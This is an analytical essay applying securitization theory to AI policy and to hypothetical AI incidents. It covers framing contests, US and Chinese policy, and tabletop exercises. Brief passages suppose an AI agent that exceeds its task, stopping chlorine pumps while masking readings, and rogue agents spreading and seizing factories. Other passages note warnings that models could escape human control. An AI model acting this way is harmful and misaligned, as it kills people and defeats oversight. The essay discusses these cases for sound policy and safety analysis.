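# Securitization theory applied to crises involving AI

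## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory, which comes from the study of international relations, describes how an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes a matter of survival, which governments then handle with emergency powers and secrecy. A serious incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) could start that process. It could tighten the hold of defence establishments on AI and speed its development, or it could make AI itself the threat that governments try to contain, as happened with some pathogens. The question is what determines which of these happens.

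The theory dates from the last years of the Cold War, when security scholars were arguing over whether their field should cover only armies and wars or also poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver thought that scholars who wanted a broader field had kept two bad assumptions from the traditionalists, that security exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. He warned that a broad enough definition of security would cover "the whole social and political agenda", and proposed studying what people do when they call something a security problem. He, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built a full theory on that idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call the approach the Copenhagen School, after the city where the three were based at a peace research institute.

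Wæver built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to perform an action rather than describe one. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, gives two of Austin's examples: saying "I do" at a wedding, and leaving a watch to a brother in a will. Such "speech acts" are neither true nor false, but they have consequences. Wæver treated invoking "security" as a speech act too. In his account, an official who says that a development threatens national security is claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

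### From a claim to an emergency

To illustrate the theory, suppose that smoke from a power plant just inside one country's border kills ten people a year in the country next door. In the same year, the first country's army fires a missile over the border and kills five. The smoke kills more people and will do so again next year, yet most people would expect the neighbour's cabinet to hold an emergency meeting about the missile, and environment ministers to discuss the smoke at a routine meeting months later.

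Somebody has to speak first. The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that declares something under threat, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allow for lobbyists and pressure groups in that role as well as governments. Here it is the neighbour's prime minister, who goes on television the night the missile lands. The *referent object* is the thing whose survival the prime minister says is at stake. Usually that is the state, though Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, also lists an industry, a religious community, a local species and the planet's climate. The *named threat* is whatever the actor says endangers the referent object, in this case the country that fired. (Many scholars write "referent subject" for the named threat, which is easy to confuse with the referent object.)

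Five deaths do not literally endanger a state's survival. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) call "existential threat" a kind of code name for a severe danger to the foundations of the existing order. Wæver wrote, more exactly, that a security problem calls into question whether the state is still a sovereign unit, and that if it is not, all its other business becomes irrelevant. So the prime minister can claim that a country which lets missiles land unanswered is no longer fully in charge of itself, without claiming that the missile will destroy the country.

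So far the speech is only a *securitizing move*. It needs the acceptance of an *audience*, the people whose support the actor must have. Here that means the cabinet, parliament, the generals and perhaps the public. If they accept the claim, the government can take *extraordinary measures*, which are actions that ordinary politics would not have allowed. It might call up reservists without a debate, seize the other country's assets or strike the launch site. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, securitization happens only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, so a prime minister whom parliament votes down has made only a securitizing move.

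Under the theory, the prime minister could give the same speech about the smoke, calling it a slow chemical attack on the nation's children. The speech would probably fail to persuade people, and Wæver's discussion of the environment suggests why. Borrowing phrases from Buzan, he writes that military threats emerge "very swiftly" and with "a sense of outrage at unfair play". They come from an opponent who wants something. Pollution is mostly a by-product. Wæver grants that this makes it no less serious, but it means the harm is not part of a contest of wills, and states have built their idea of security around such contests.

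### The scale, and what moves an issue along it

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place issues on a scale with three positions. An issue is non-politicized when the state does not deal with it and hardly anyone debates it. It is politicized when it has become part of public policy, so that a government must make decisions about it and find money for it. It is securitized when actors treat it as too urgent to be handled under the established political rules.

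The smoke may stay at the bottom of the scale for years, while doctors downwind record bronchitis and nobody connects it with the chimney. A study of hospital admissions and a few newspaper stories could move it to the middle, where ministers negotiate over filters and courts award damages. It would reach the top only if someone persuaded parliament that the plant justifies a measure such as sabotage. The missile can also end up lower on the scale than expected. If the firing country explains within the hour that a drill went wrong, apologizes and compensates the families, the prime minister may make no securitizing move, and the five deaths may be handled as a legal matter.

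Governments do not treat issues as security threats in proportion to how many people they kill. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet since September 2001 governments have treated terrorism as the primary threat and traffic accidents as a normal part of life. According to the University of Tübingen's *Securitisation and the Environment*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde themselves judged that nobody had succeeded in securitizing the environment at the global level, because the alarm had never taken policy outside ordinary politics. Other scholars disagree, partly over how extraordinary a measure has to be to count as evidence of securitization.

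*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) lists three "facilitating conditions" that help a securitizing move succeed. First, the speech should follow a familiar plot, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker should have authority. Third, the threat should have a history that people associate with danger, which is a great advantage when the threat is a missile, since everyone already knows it is a weapon. Lene Hansen, a scholar within the Copenhagen tradition, has objected to the second condition. If securitization depends on authoritative speech, then the people most exposed to a danger, such as the families downwind of the plant, may be the least able to raise the alarm.

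Wæver adds the condition that the speaker must have the means to act. A government that declares an invasion intolerable needs an army, and one that declares a protest movement intolerable needs police who will obey and enough legitimacy to use them. A failed move also harms the speaker, because invoking survival and getting no response shows weakness on the most important question. Wæver interprets the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989 this way. For decades their leaders had met unrest by invoking the security of the system, and loyal elites had fallen into line. When the final crisis came, no one in the inner circle wanted to be the one to call for order.

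It is hard to say how often securitizing moves fail. In *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), a survey of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note that researchers have mostly picked cases in which securitization succeeded. The literature is therefore a better guide to how emergencies come about than to how likely they are.

### Haste, secrecy and a smaller circle

Securitization theorists expect a successful move to change how a government decides, whatever the subject. The reasons are in the structure of the claim.

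Security issues are handled in haste because they take priority. If the state may lose its capacity to settle any question, that threat comes before all other issues, and time spent on consultation looks like time given to the enemy. Wæver borrows this reasoning from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. In an ultimate test between two wills, each side's first logical step is to commit all its forces, because a reserve is useful only if the side survives to use it.

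Secrecy helps only against a threat that can listen and adapt. After a missile attack, an open parliamentary debate on gaps in the air defences would inform the people who fired the missile. But classifying data on the smoke from a plant's chimney would protect no one from the smoke, and would make it harder for outside scientists to find the cause. A government that had securitized the plant might classify the data anyway, because secrecy is a routine part of handling security issues.

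Partly as a result, fewer people take part in the decisions. Only a small group may see the secret material and command the means of response, and urgency gives them a reason not to include others. Baele and Thomson describe this narrowing of the space for political contestation as the Copenhagen School's central worry. Wæver argued that power holders can always try to securitize an issue "to gain control over it". Since elites decide what counts as a security problem, he saw no reliable way to stop them from securitizing issues for selfish ends.

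The response may still be right in a given case, since a country under missile fire may well need speed and discretion. But its measures come as a set designed for war, and Wæver collects several warnings about applying them to other problems. Richard Moss argued that the centralized state response that suits organized violence is inefficient against most environmental problems. Daniel Deudney feared that the security label would bring "us versus them" thinking with it. In the case of the smoke, that thinking would focus the neighbour on the foreign chimney and distract it from its own.

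### Who has to be convinced

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made the process depend on the audience but wrote little about the audience itself. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* describes the audience in their model as simply accepting or rejecting the claim. The claim succeeds if it gains enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but they give no way of measuring resonance. Wæver has since agreed that the term needs a better definition.

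Thierry Balzacq, who has repeatedly sought to reform the theory from within, gave the audience a more active part. He argues that the actor works on listeners through metaphors, images and emotions, and that listeners draw their own conclusions from what they already know and fear. He, Léonard and Ruzicka also accept that one speech may face several audiences. Mark Salter had identified four settings for these audiences (popular, elite, technocratic and scientific), each with its own expectations. For example, a prime minister who talks of national honour on television will need to show the defence committee trajectories and debris analysis. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act.

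In his study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Paul Roe distinguished moral support from formal support. He found that Tony Blair had failed to win moral support from the public but had obtained formal support from Parliament. The invasion went ahead, so formal support was enough, at least to start a war. Formal support is also useful to historians because they can date it.

A parliamentary vote is an imperfect sign that an audience has accepted a claim, since members may vote out of party loyalty. Jackson suggested using a change of policy as the sign instead, but policies change by degrees and for many reasons. The problem is worse when the enabling audience is a dozen officials in a closed room, because outsiders can infer acceptance only from the extraordinary measures it was supposed to explain. The charge of circularity seems fair. The best protection is to look for evidence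 of acceptance that is separate from the measure, such as minutes, testimony, a recorded vote, or a court's reasons for declining to intervene.

The concepts of audience and emergency are both hard to apply in states without competitive politics, where ordinary and extraordinary rule are difficult to tell apart. Claire Wilkinson, writing on Kyrgyzstan, criticized the theory's assumption that European ideas of state and society hold everywhere. Juha Vuori, who worked on China, replied in effect that even authoritarian leaders must protect their legitimacy, so they too need somebody's acceptance, though analysts have to reconsider whose.

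### Words or facts

In his 1995 essay, Wæver argued that an issue is by definition a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". Realists, whose theory of international relations starts from material power, reject this definition. They argue that some things, such as missiles, are dangerous whatever anyone calls them, and that leaders who ignore this lose wars.

Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Wæver was writing about the label "security", which he called a political choice that tends to bring certain remedies with it. He did not deny that pollution or armies kill people. In the invented example, the deaths are real whether there are five or ten, but their number does not determine which government ministry should respond.

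Balzacq's objection is harder to answer. He separates an "internalist" view, in which the utterance itself changes the situation, from an "externalist" one, in which circumstances have their own effect and determine who can speak and what listeners will believe. A prime minister responding to a missile from a country that invaded twenty years ago would find it easy to ask for war, while one responding to an identical missile from an old ally would not, and the two would need different speeches. Wæver has conceded that arguments powerful in one period or place can sound absurd in another. Holger Stritzel and others think this concession contradicts the claim that the utterance itself changes the situation, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that few scholars of securitization would now leave context out.

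The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful test of how far facts determine framing, since governments faced the same virus at the same time. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war" and several other leaders used the same language, while Sweden, as Baele and Thomson note, favoured softer appeals to individual responsibility. The facts limited the framing without dictating it, because no leader could have closed a country over a disease nobody had seen. The most defensible position, between Wæver's early formula and the realists' view, is that events determine which claims an audience will find believable, and actors choose among those claims.

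### Security without a declaration

The Paris School disputes the more basic idea that securitization needs a dramatic moment. It is a loose group of scholars, the best known of whom is Didier Bigo, and it draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Michel Foucault. They study what Bigo calls professionals of insecurity, such as police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, who share databases, training and ways of thinking, and who claim to know better than outsiders where danger lies. Bigo argues that their daily work has joined migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single "security continuum", without any leader having to announce it, and has obscured other ways of seeing those issues, for example as matters of social inequality.

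Research supports this. Balzacq traced how the European Union's systems for exchanging information, including databases that officials made interoperable, extended the reach of security work and turned some of their users into security professionals. Tugba Basaran found that governments had used ordinary laws to set up the seemingly exceptional airport waiting zones where states hold arriving foreigners. If these cases are typical, an analyst who waits for a state of emergency will miss most securitization.

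In the invented example, radar operators detect the missile and report it to the general staff within minutes. Air-quality monitors detect the smoke, and their readings go to an environmental agency that publishes them once a quarter. Existing institutions have thus assigned the missile to the military and the smoke to civil servants before any politician has spoken. The prime minister's speech then confirms a division that resulted from procurement decisions and reporting lines set years earlier.

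Defenders of the Copenhagen model can reply that routines need an origin, and that many security bureaucracies began with a successful claim about survival. Also, if every database and border check counts as securitization, the word becomes too broad to distinguish anything, and Baele and Thomson report complaints that it is already a catch-all. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka think the two approaches can work together, and many researchers combine them. Researchers using the Copenhagen model look for a claim, a date and a break with normal procedure, while those using Bigo's approach look for contracts, staffing and data flows that accumulate without any break. Both approaches can apply to the same issue, as when a crisis speech builds on existing routines.

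### Ways out, and a larger scale

*Desecuritization* is the return of an issue from security politics to ordinary political argument. Wæver modeled it on the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when West German leaders tried to reassure Eastern European regimes to give them fewer excuses for treating every contact with the West as subversion. In the example, the two countries might set up a hotline and a joint inquiry, and a year later their diplomats would be arguing about compensation. The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization, although Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization sets out criteria under which securitization would be morally right.

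*Riskification* means treating an issue as a long-term risk to be managed by rules and precaution, without presenting it as a direct threat to survival. For the power plant, this would include emission limits, monitoring stations and compulsory insurance.

*Macrosecuritization* is securitization on a scale above the single state. Buzan and Wæver took up the idea in 2009, and Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, notes that in some cases the referent object is the planet or all of humanity. The contrast that matters most for AI is between *national securitization* and *humanity securitization*. In national securitization, the referent object is the state and the named threat is usually a rival. In humanity securitization, the referent object is all of humanity and the named threat is the danger itself. A missile fits the national pattern almost automatically, but it would fit the humanity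 pattern only if someone persuaded both rival governments that missiles themselves were the threat. The late Nathan Sears developed a theory of why such attempts so often fail.

In a 1995 essay, Wæver argued that there was no established tradition of "security" outside the state. He doubted that even a society could act as a securitizing actor, since society "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for". Humanity has still fewer institutions that could speak in its name, so securitizing a threat on its behalf is likely to be difficult. Those who claim to speak for humanity may also express the fears of only some people. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of suicide terrorism, which speakers often present as a global threat although it worries some populations far more than others.

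## How AI was already framed as a security issue

Officials, companies and researchers had been calling AI a security issue for years before 2026, so a serious incident would reach people who already knew the argument. The argument has two versions. In national securitization, speakers describe AI as an asset that the country must not lose to a rival (for American speakers, nearly always China), and they propose building faster and guarding the results. In humanity securitization, they describe AI as a danger in itself and propose restraint. Speakers often mix the two. Most research on the subject measures what speakers said, so it can show that they made securitizing moves but not whether those moves succeeded.

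### The American texts

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studies 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. It labels passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counts how often each code appears and how often each pair appears together. It distinguishes three logics. A text follows a threat logic if it identifies an antagonist, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. It follows a risk logic, which is close to riskification, if it discusses the underlying causes of possible harm and proposes precautions. It belongs to ordinary politics if it treats AI as one more issue to govern by weighing trade-offs.

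Only two of the 25 texts belonged to ordinary politics, but this does not show that the country had securitized AI almost completely, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had searched government websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risk or emerging threats. The counts better show how the vocabulary divides. Writers seldom discussed enemies and catastrophe in the same passage. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "regulation" appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once.

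Government texts show the same division. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%, and China is mentioned 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60% and "regulation" 20.32%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that each body writes according to its mandate. They also note that most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they consider the evidence for a party effect inconclusive. Topic probably matters too, since "militarization" reached 43.7% in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which has no military mission.

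Outside government, most scientific and technical texts treated humanity as the referent object. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class that statement as threat-based. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety also warned of existential risk to humanity, but their statements fall under the risk logic because they proposed research and international governance.

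National and humanity securitization sometimes lead to the same measure. If Washington makes AI companies protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from Chinese theft, the same protection also keeps the weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think the choice of referent object matters less than how speakers frame the threat and which measures follow.

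### One word in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide through each set and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

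NPMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) · P(y) ) ] ÷ ( −log₂ P(x, y) )

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other.

| | Term with the most links | Terms closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
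| United States | risk | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | *anquan* (safety and security) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, American and Chinese governments use the same word to mean different things. EU officials certify a product, much as they would a medical device. American officials want a system that performs reliably. Chinese officials want a service that does not disturb social order, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both technical safety and national security. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", and they expect it to obstruct cooperation even between governments that sincerely want it.

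The American result is weak. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, and a single use of a word falls inside 15 successive windows, so each word probably occurred once in the whole American set. The set also includes Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in 2025.

A larger problem is that Guo and Zhang assume all three jurisdictions had securitized AI and ask what came afterwards. But health, reliability and certification are terms from ordinary product regulation, and only the Chinese texts have a word for threat among the five terms closest to safety. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement.

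### *Situational Awareness*

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, illustrates the difference between the two framings. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, predicts that AI will soon automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. The essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one refers unambiguously to a danger that AI poses to humanity.

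Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The scenario that worries him most is that China or another adversary steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before progress explodes. If he saw AI itself as the threat, he would presumably worry about the automated researcher no matter who owned it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also class his essay as national securitization, although its referent object is, strictly speaking, the "free world", with the United States as its representative.

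Critics who read the essay through securitization theory argue that it helps to create the race it describes and that its reasoning is circular. Aschenbrenner uses the rivalry with China to rule out a pause in AI development, then argues that AI should be treated as a matter of national security because a pause is impossible. He presents that treatment as inevitable, but others, such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht, have argued that it is not.

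Some of Aschenbrenner's sympathizers replied that he thinks researchers could make superintelligence safe within months if they had the time. On that view, a lead of a year or two over China would be a safety measure, because American developers could spend six months of it on the problem. Others said he may simply be right about China, in which case the word counts reflect his judgment without discrediting it. Still others doubted that rival governments would ever unite against AI, and thought national security officials were best placed to persuade a Trump administration to act.

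The argument about the lead is a good answer to the charge that Aschenbrenner neglects humanity. But it assumes that a government that had built a lead in the name of national survival would then agree to let it shrink. The critics cite the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because it continued after the German bomb programme had failed.

### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) shows how thoroughly the leading companies adopted the language of national securitization in their replies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models,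 partly on national security grounds. Anthropic endorsed the goal of American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful systems quickly.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such requests, that the national security benefit of each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove. This use of securitization is unusual because the companies invoked survival to get rid of ordinary law, not to gain powers beyond it. The tactic predates current models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

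Abiri objects that deregulation cannot produce a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a reasonable argument against sacrificing safety rules for speed, but it may backfire as an answer to the securitizing move, because an audience that hears how close the rival is could become more afraid of losing.

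The companies wanted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and the House of Representatives passed one in May 2025. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but Congress did not enact the moratorium. This securitizing move failed to win formal support, though members of Congress could have had reasons for protecting state laws that were unrelated to the security argument.

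The finished Action Plan also contained less about China than the companies' letters might suggest. NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, complains that it mentions China exactly twice and "lacks geopolitical perspective". But Trump had commissioned the plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a goal that implies competition with China even when the plan doesn't name it.

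### Familiar and unfamiliar AI

Some kinds of AI may be easier to securitize than others. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) argues this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Max calls commercial systems "low" AGI and secret state systems "high" AGI, after an old distinction between the "high" politics of war and survival and the "low" politics of trade and welfare. The argument rests on construal-level theory from social psychology, which holds that people think about close things concretely and distant things abstractly.

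A programmer who works with a chatbot every day knows its typical mistakes, and will weigh an official's claim that chatbots threaten civilization against that experience. Almost nobody has experience of a foreign army's classified AI, so claims about it meet little resistance.

Max gives three factors that could help a government securitize commercial AI anyway. The technology might come closer to offering a decisive military advantage. Rivalry between states might already have made audiences receptive. And the government might classify development, which would leave fewer people with the first-hand knowledge to challenge official claims. If Max is right about classification, securitization can reinforce itself, because secrecy removes the people best able to question the reasons for it.

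Max's paper is theoretical and leaves the testing to others. One difficulty is that frontier AI's developers have the most direct experience of it and have issued some of the gravest warnings. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes warnings by Anthropic researchers that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Familiarity may reassure customers, who mostly see finished products, more than it reassures researchers who see what models do in testing.

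### China

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government securitized AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The audience therefore plays a different role than it does in Washington. Beijing hardly needs a city government's permission to take emergency measures, but it needs the city to build laboratories and data centres.

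Creemers, reviewing Zeng's 2022 book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* under the same title, writes that China's leadership appealed to old traumas, such as the "century of humiliation" by foreign powers, and to current fears about the United States. In response, the United States and its allies began to securitize the relationship too, which discouraged investors, entrepreneurs and skilled workers from entering Chinese AI.

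Chinese officials have also seen AI as a threat to the regime. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the chatbot's success made them anxious about falling behind and about ideological security at home. They responded by regulating generative AI while promoting Chinese versions of it. The rules of July 2023 reflect both aims. Abiri recounts that the government dropped the blanket licensing proposed in its draft but still required security assessments, filing of algorithms and adherence to "core socialist values". Later, the technical success of the Chinese company DeepSeek caused similar anxiety in the United States.

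In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Bartley (2025) offers evidence that China changed how it governed AI as well as how it talked about it. For years local governments had competed to develop AI with little central direction, but Bartley finds that Beijing took firmer control from 2022, and attributes this partly to American export bans. The timing only partly supports this explanation, because the two policy documents Bartley cites for the shift date from July 2021 and August 2022, before the large American chip controls of October 2022. Only earlier American pressure could have prompted them.

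The idea that AI is a danger in itself has had a more mixed reception in Beijing. In September 2026, after a week of extinction warnings from Silicon Valley, China dismissed what it regarded as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes China's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. If so, Chinese officials can interpret an American speaker's securitizing move on behalf of humanity as one on behalf of the United States.

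Yet Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that some may read the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and notes that the article does not call for slowing down.

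### Language and measures

The clearest success among these moves before the summer of 2026 concerned chips. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence identified advanced semiconductors as a "chokepoint" that the United States could use against China. AFPC's *Defense Dossier* (2024) traces the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 to that advice. Max counts the 2022 controls as a successful securitization because they turned commercial supply chains into strategic ones.

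The controls were extraordinary mainly in their reach. Officials used export licensing, an established power, and did not have to declare an emergency. A strict reader of the Copenhagen School might therefore call the controls ordinary trade policy. The Paris School would see them as a typical case of a security bureaucracy extending a routine tool to a new field. On either reading, the controls show that the government acted on the claim that China's access to chips was a danger, which a speech or report alone could not show.

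Bolder proposals had made less progress. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation was a securitizing move, but Congress did not have to follow it.

Humanity securitization had produced even less. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug companies and aircraft makers face similar requirements. They think securitization would probably have been necessary only for a much stronger measure, such as government registration, monitoring and control of every AI system above a certain capability. The US government had adopted no such measure, and Trump had revoked Biden's order, including the reporting rule.

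China is harder to judge because its government could impose security assessments and central direction without departing from how it normally rules. Bartley's evidence shows that Beijing tightened control, but not that it first needed anyone to accept a claim that survival was at stake.

By the start of 2026, American officials had thus used strong measures to restrict a foreign rival's access to AI, but very few against AI developers at home. That changed in June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic, an American company, and forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models.

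## How an incident gets a named threat

When something goes badly wrong, politicians and officials start arguing about what it means before anyone has established what happened. Political scientists call this argument a framing contest. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) compares 15 of these contests and describes both governments and their critics as trying to escape blame, strengthen their own position and promote policies they already supported. An AI incident would start the same kind of argument, and the winner would largely decide which threat was named.

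People argue about how much the event matters and what caused it. Some dismiss it as an unfortunate accident that calls for no change. Others treat it as a threat to arrangements that were working well, and defend the people in charge. Critics present it as proof that the arrangements had failed, and demand resignations and reform. Governments usually blame an enemy or bad luck, while critics blame something the government did or neglected. A foreign attacker is therefore a convenient threat for a government to name. If the named threat is a domestic company or its AI, people will ask who allowed the company to build the AI.

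The press and official inquiries strongly influenced how these contests ended. Governments tended to do better when experts ran the inquiry than when politicians did, and long-serving leaders found it harder to blame anyone else. These are only tendencies, since they come from just 15 cases.

The Madrid train bombings of March 2004 show how much can depend on which threat is named. The bombs killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. Within hours, Spain's government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group it had taken a hard line against. If Islamists were responsible, voters might connect the attack with the government's unpopular support for the invasion of Iraq. By polling day the police had found strong evidence that Islamists were responsible, and the government lost.

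### One attack, told four times

Suppose that one winter night an intruder gets into the control system of a water utility that serves 300,000 people. The chlorine pumps stop, while the screens in the control room go on showing normal readings. Over the next two weeks eleven people die of infections. (A cyberattack did disrupt water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, though without a confirmed role for AI.)

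Investigators establish that the commands came through servers in a rival country and that someone paid for the attack with a stolen credit card. They also establish that an AI agent did nearly all the work, using a commercial model from a domestic company whose safeguards had failed. The only instruction left in the agent's logs was to copy the customers' billing records, with no mention of pumps.

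The defence minister points to the servers and names the rival state as the threat. The referent object is the minister's own state, which has just failed to protect its drinking water. Because the evidence is secret, the audience is only the head of government, the security cabinet and a few senior members of parliament. If they accept the claim, the government might strike the rival's networks, tighten export controls and pay for a classified programme of AI cyber weapons. It would probably need help with that programme from the domestic company whose safeguards failed, which would make the company a national asset.

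For the chief of police, the stolen card matters more, because it suggests an extortion gang whose tool did more damage than the gang intended. The referent object is then public safety, and the audience is the legislators and judges who might approve arrest warrants, longer sentences and identity checks on people who use powerful models. Most of this is ordinary law enforcement, so the issue may never become securitized. It would if the police chief persuaded parliament that the gang were terrorists, because parliament might then accept detention without charge or bulk monitoring of what people type into AI systems.

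Lawyers for the victims' families blame the company, which they say sold a model it knew to be unsafe. They make the water utility's customers the referent object. They have to convince a court, a regulator and eventually the voters. The likely measures are damages, safety inspections and a licensing system, which together amount to riskification. But a frightened government could order the company to withdraw the model overnight, which would be an extraordinary measure if the government had no established power to do so.

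Finally, some AI researchers think the billing records are the important clue. Nobody appears to have told the agent to touch the pumps. The researchers argue that the same failure in a much more capable system could kill far more people, so they name the AI itself as the threat and humanity as the referent object. Their audience is the hardest to convince because it includes the heads of several governments, including the rival's. The measure would be a halt to training more capable models, with inspectors to check that every country complied.

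The researchers also have the least authority of the four, with no police or army to command, and they are probably the slowest. Tracing a server may take hours, but working out why an agent did something could take weeks, and by then the defence minister may already have struck back. A government that has just attacked its rival's networks will struggle to arrange joint inspections with that rival. Some measures, such as fitting the pumps with manual controls, would suit all four accounts, but these measures need no securitizing move.

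### What officials did in exercises

RAND, an American research organization, has put people in almost this position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US president's most senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that the attack had been carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

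In every run the players discussed who the attacker was and whether China was involved. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw that they could not do all of these, because it would be very hard to mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

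Players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. This is a problem if it takes longer to identify a rogue AI than to suspect a rival, because officials would be under the most pressure to act while China was still a leading suspect.

Once players in all four runs knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack the agents, by means ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing. But even with AI as the named threat, at least some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted plans for developing it quickly during an attack.

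The exercise is limited as evidence because only 17 of its 50 participants were current or former government officials; the rest were analysts. The bigger limit is that an expert told everyone in the second round that AI agents were to blame. In a real crisis, agencies, companies and foreign governments would all contest that finding. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials might do about a named threat than of how they would come to agree on one.

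*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a scenario that left the threat more ambiguous. Players received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have achieved AGI. In a July 2026 war game for members of Congress, however, China was the attacker from the start. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Defense One (2026) reports that the organizers asked journalists to leave so that lawmakers and their staff could take part more candidly.

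*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a different difficulty, which arose in exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed and turning on a strategic asset, so a government in that position has an obvious reason to concentrate on the criminals.

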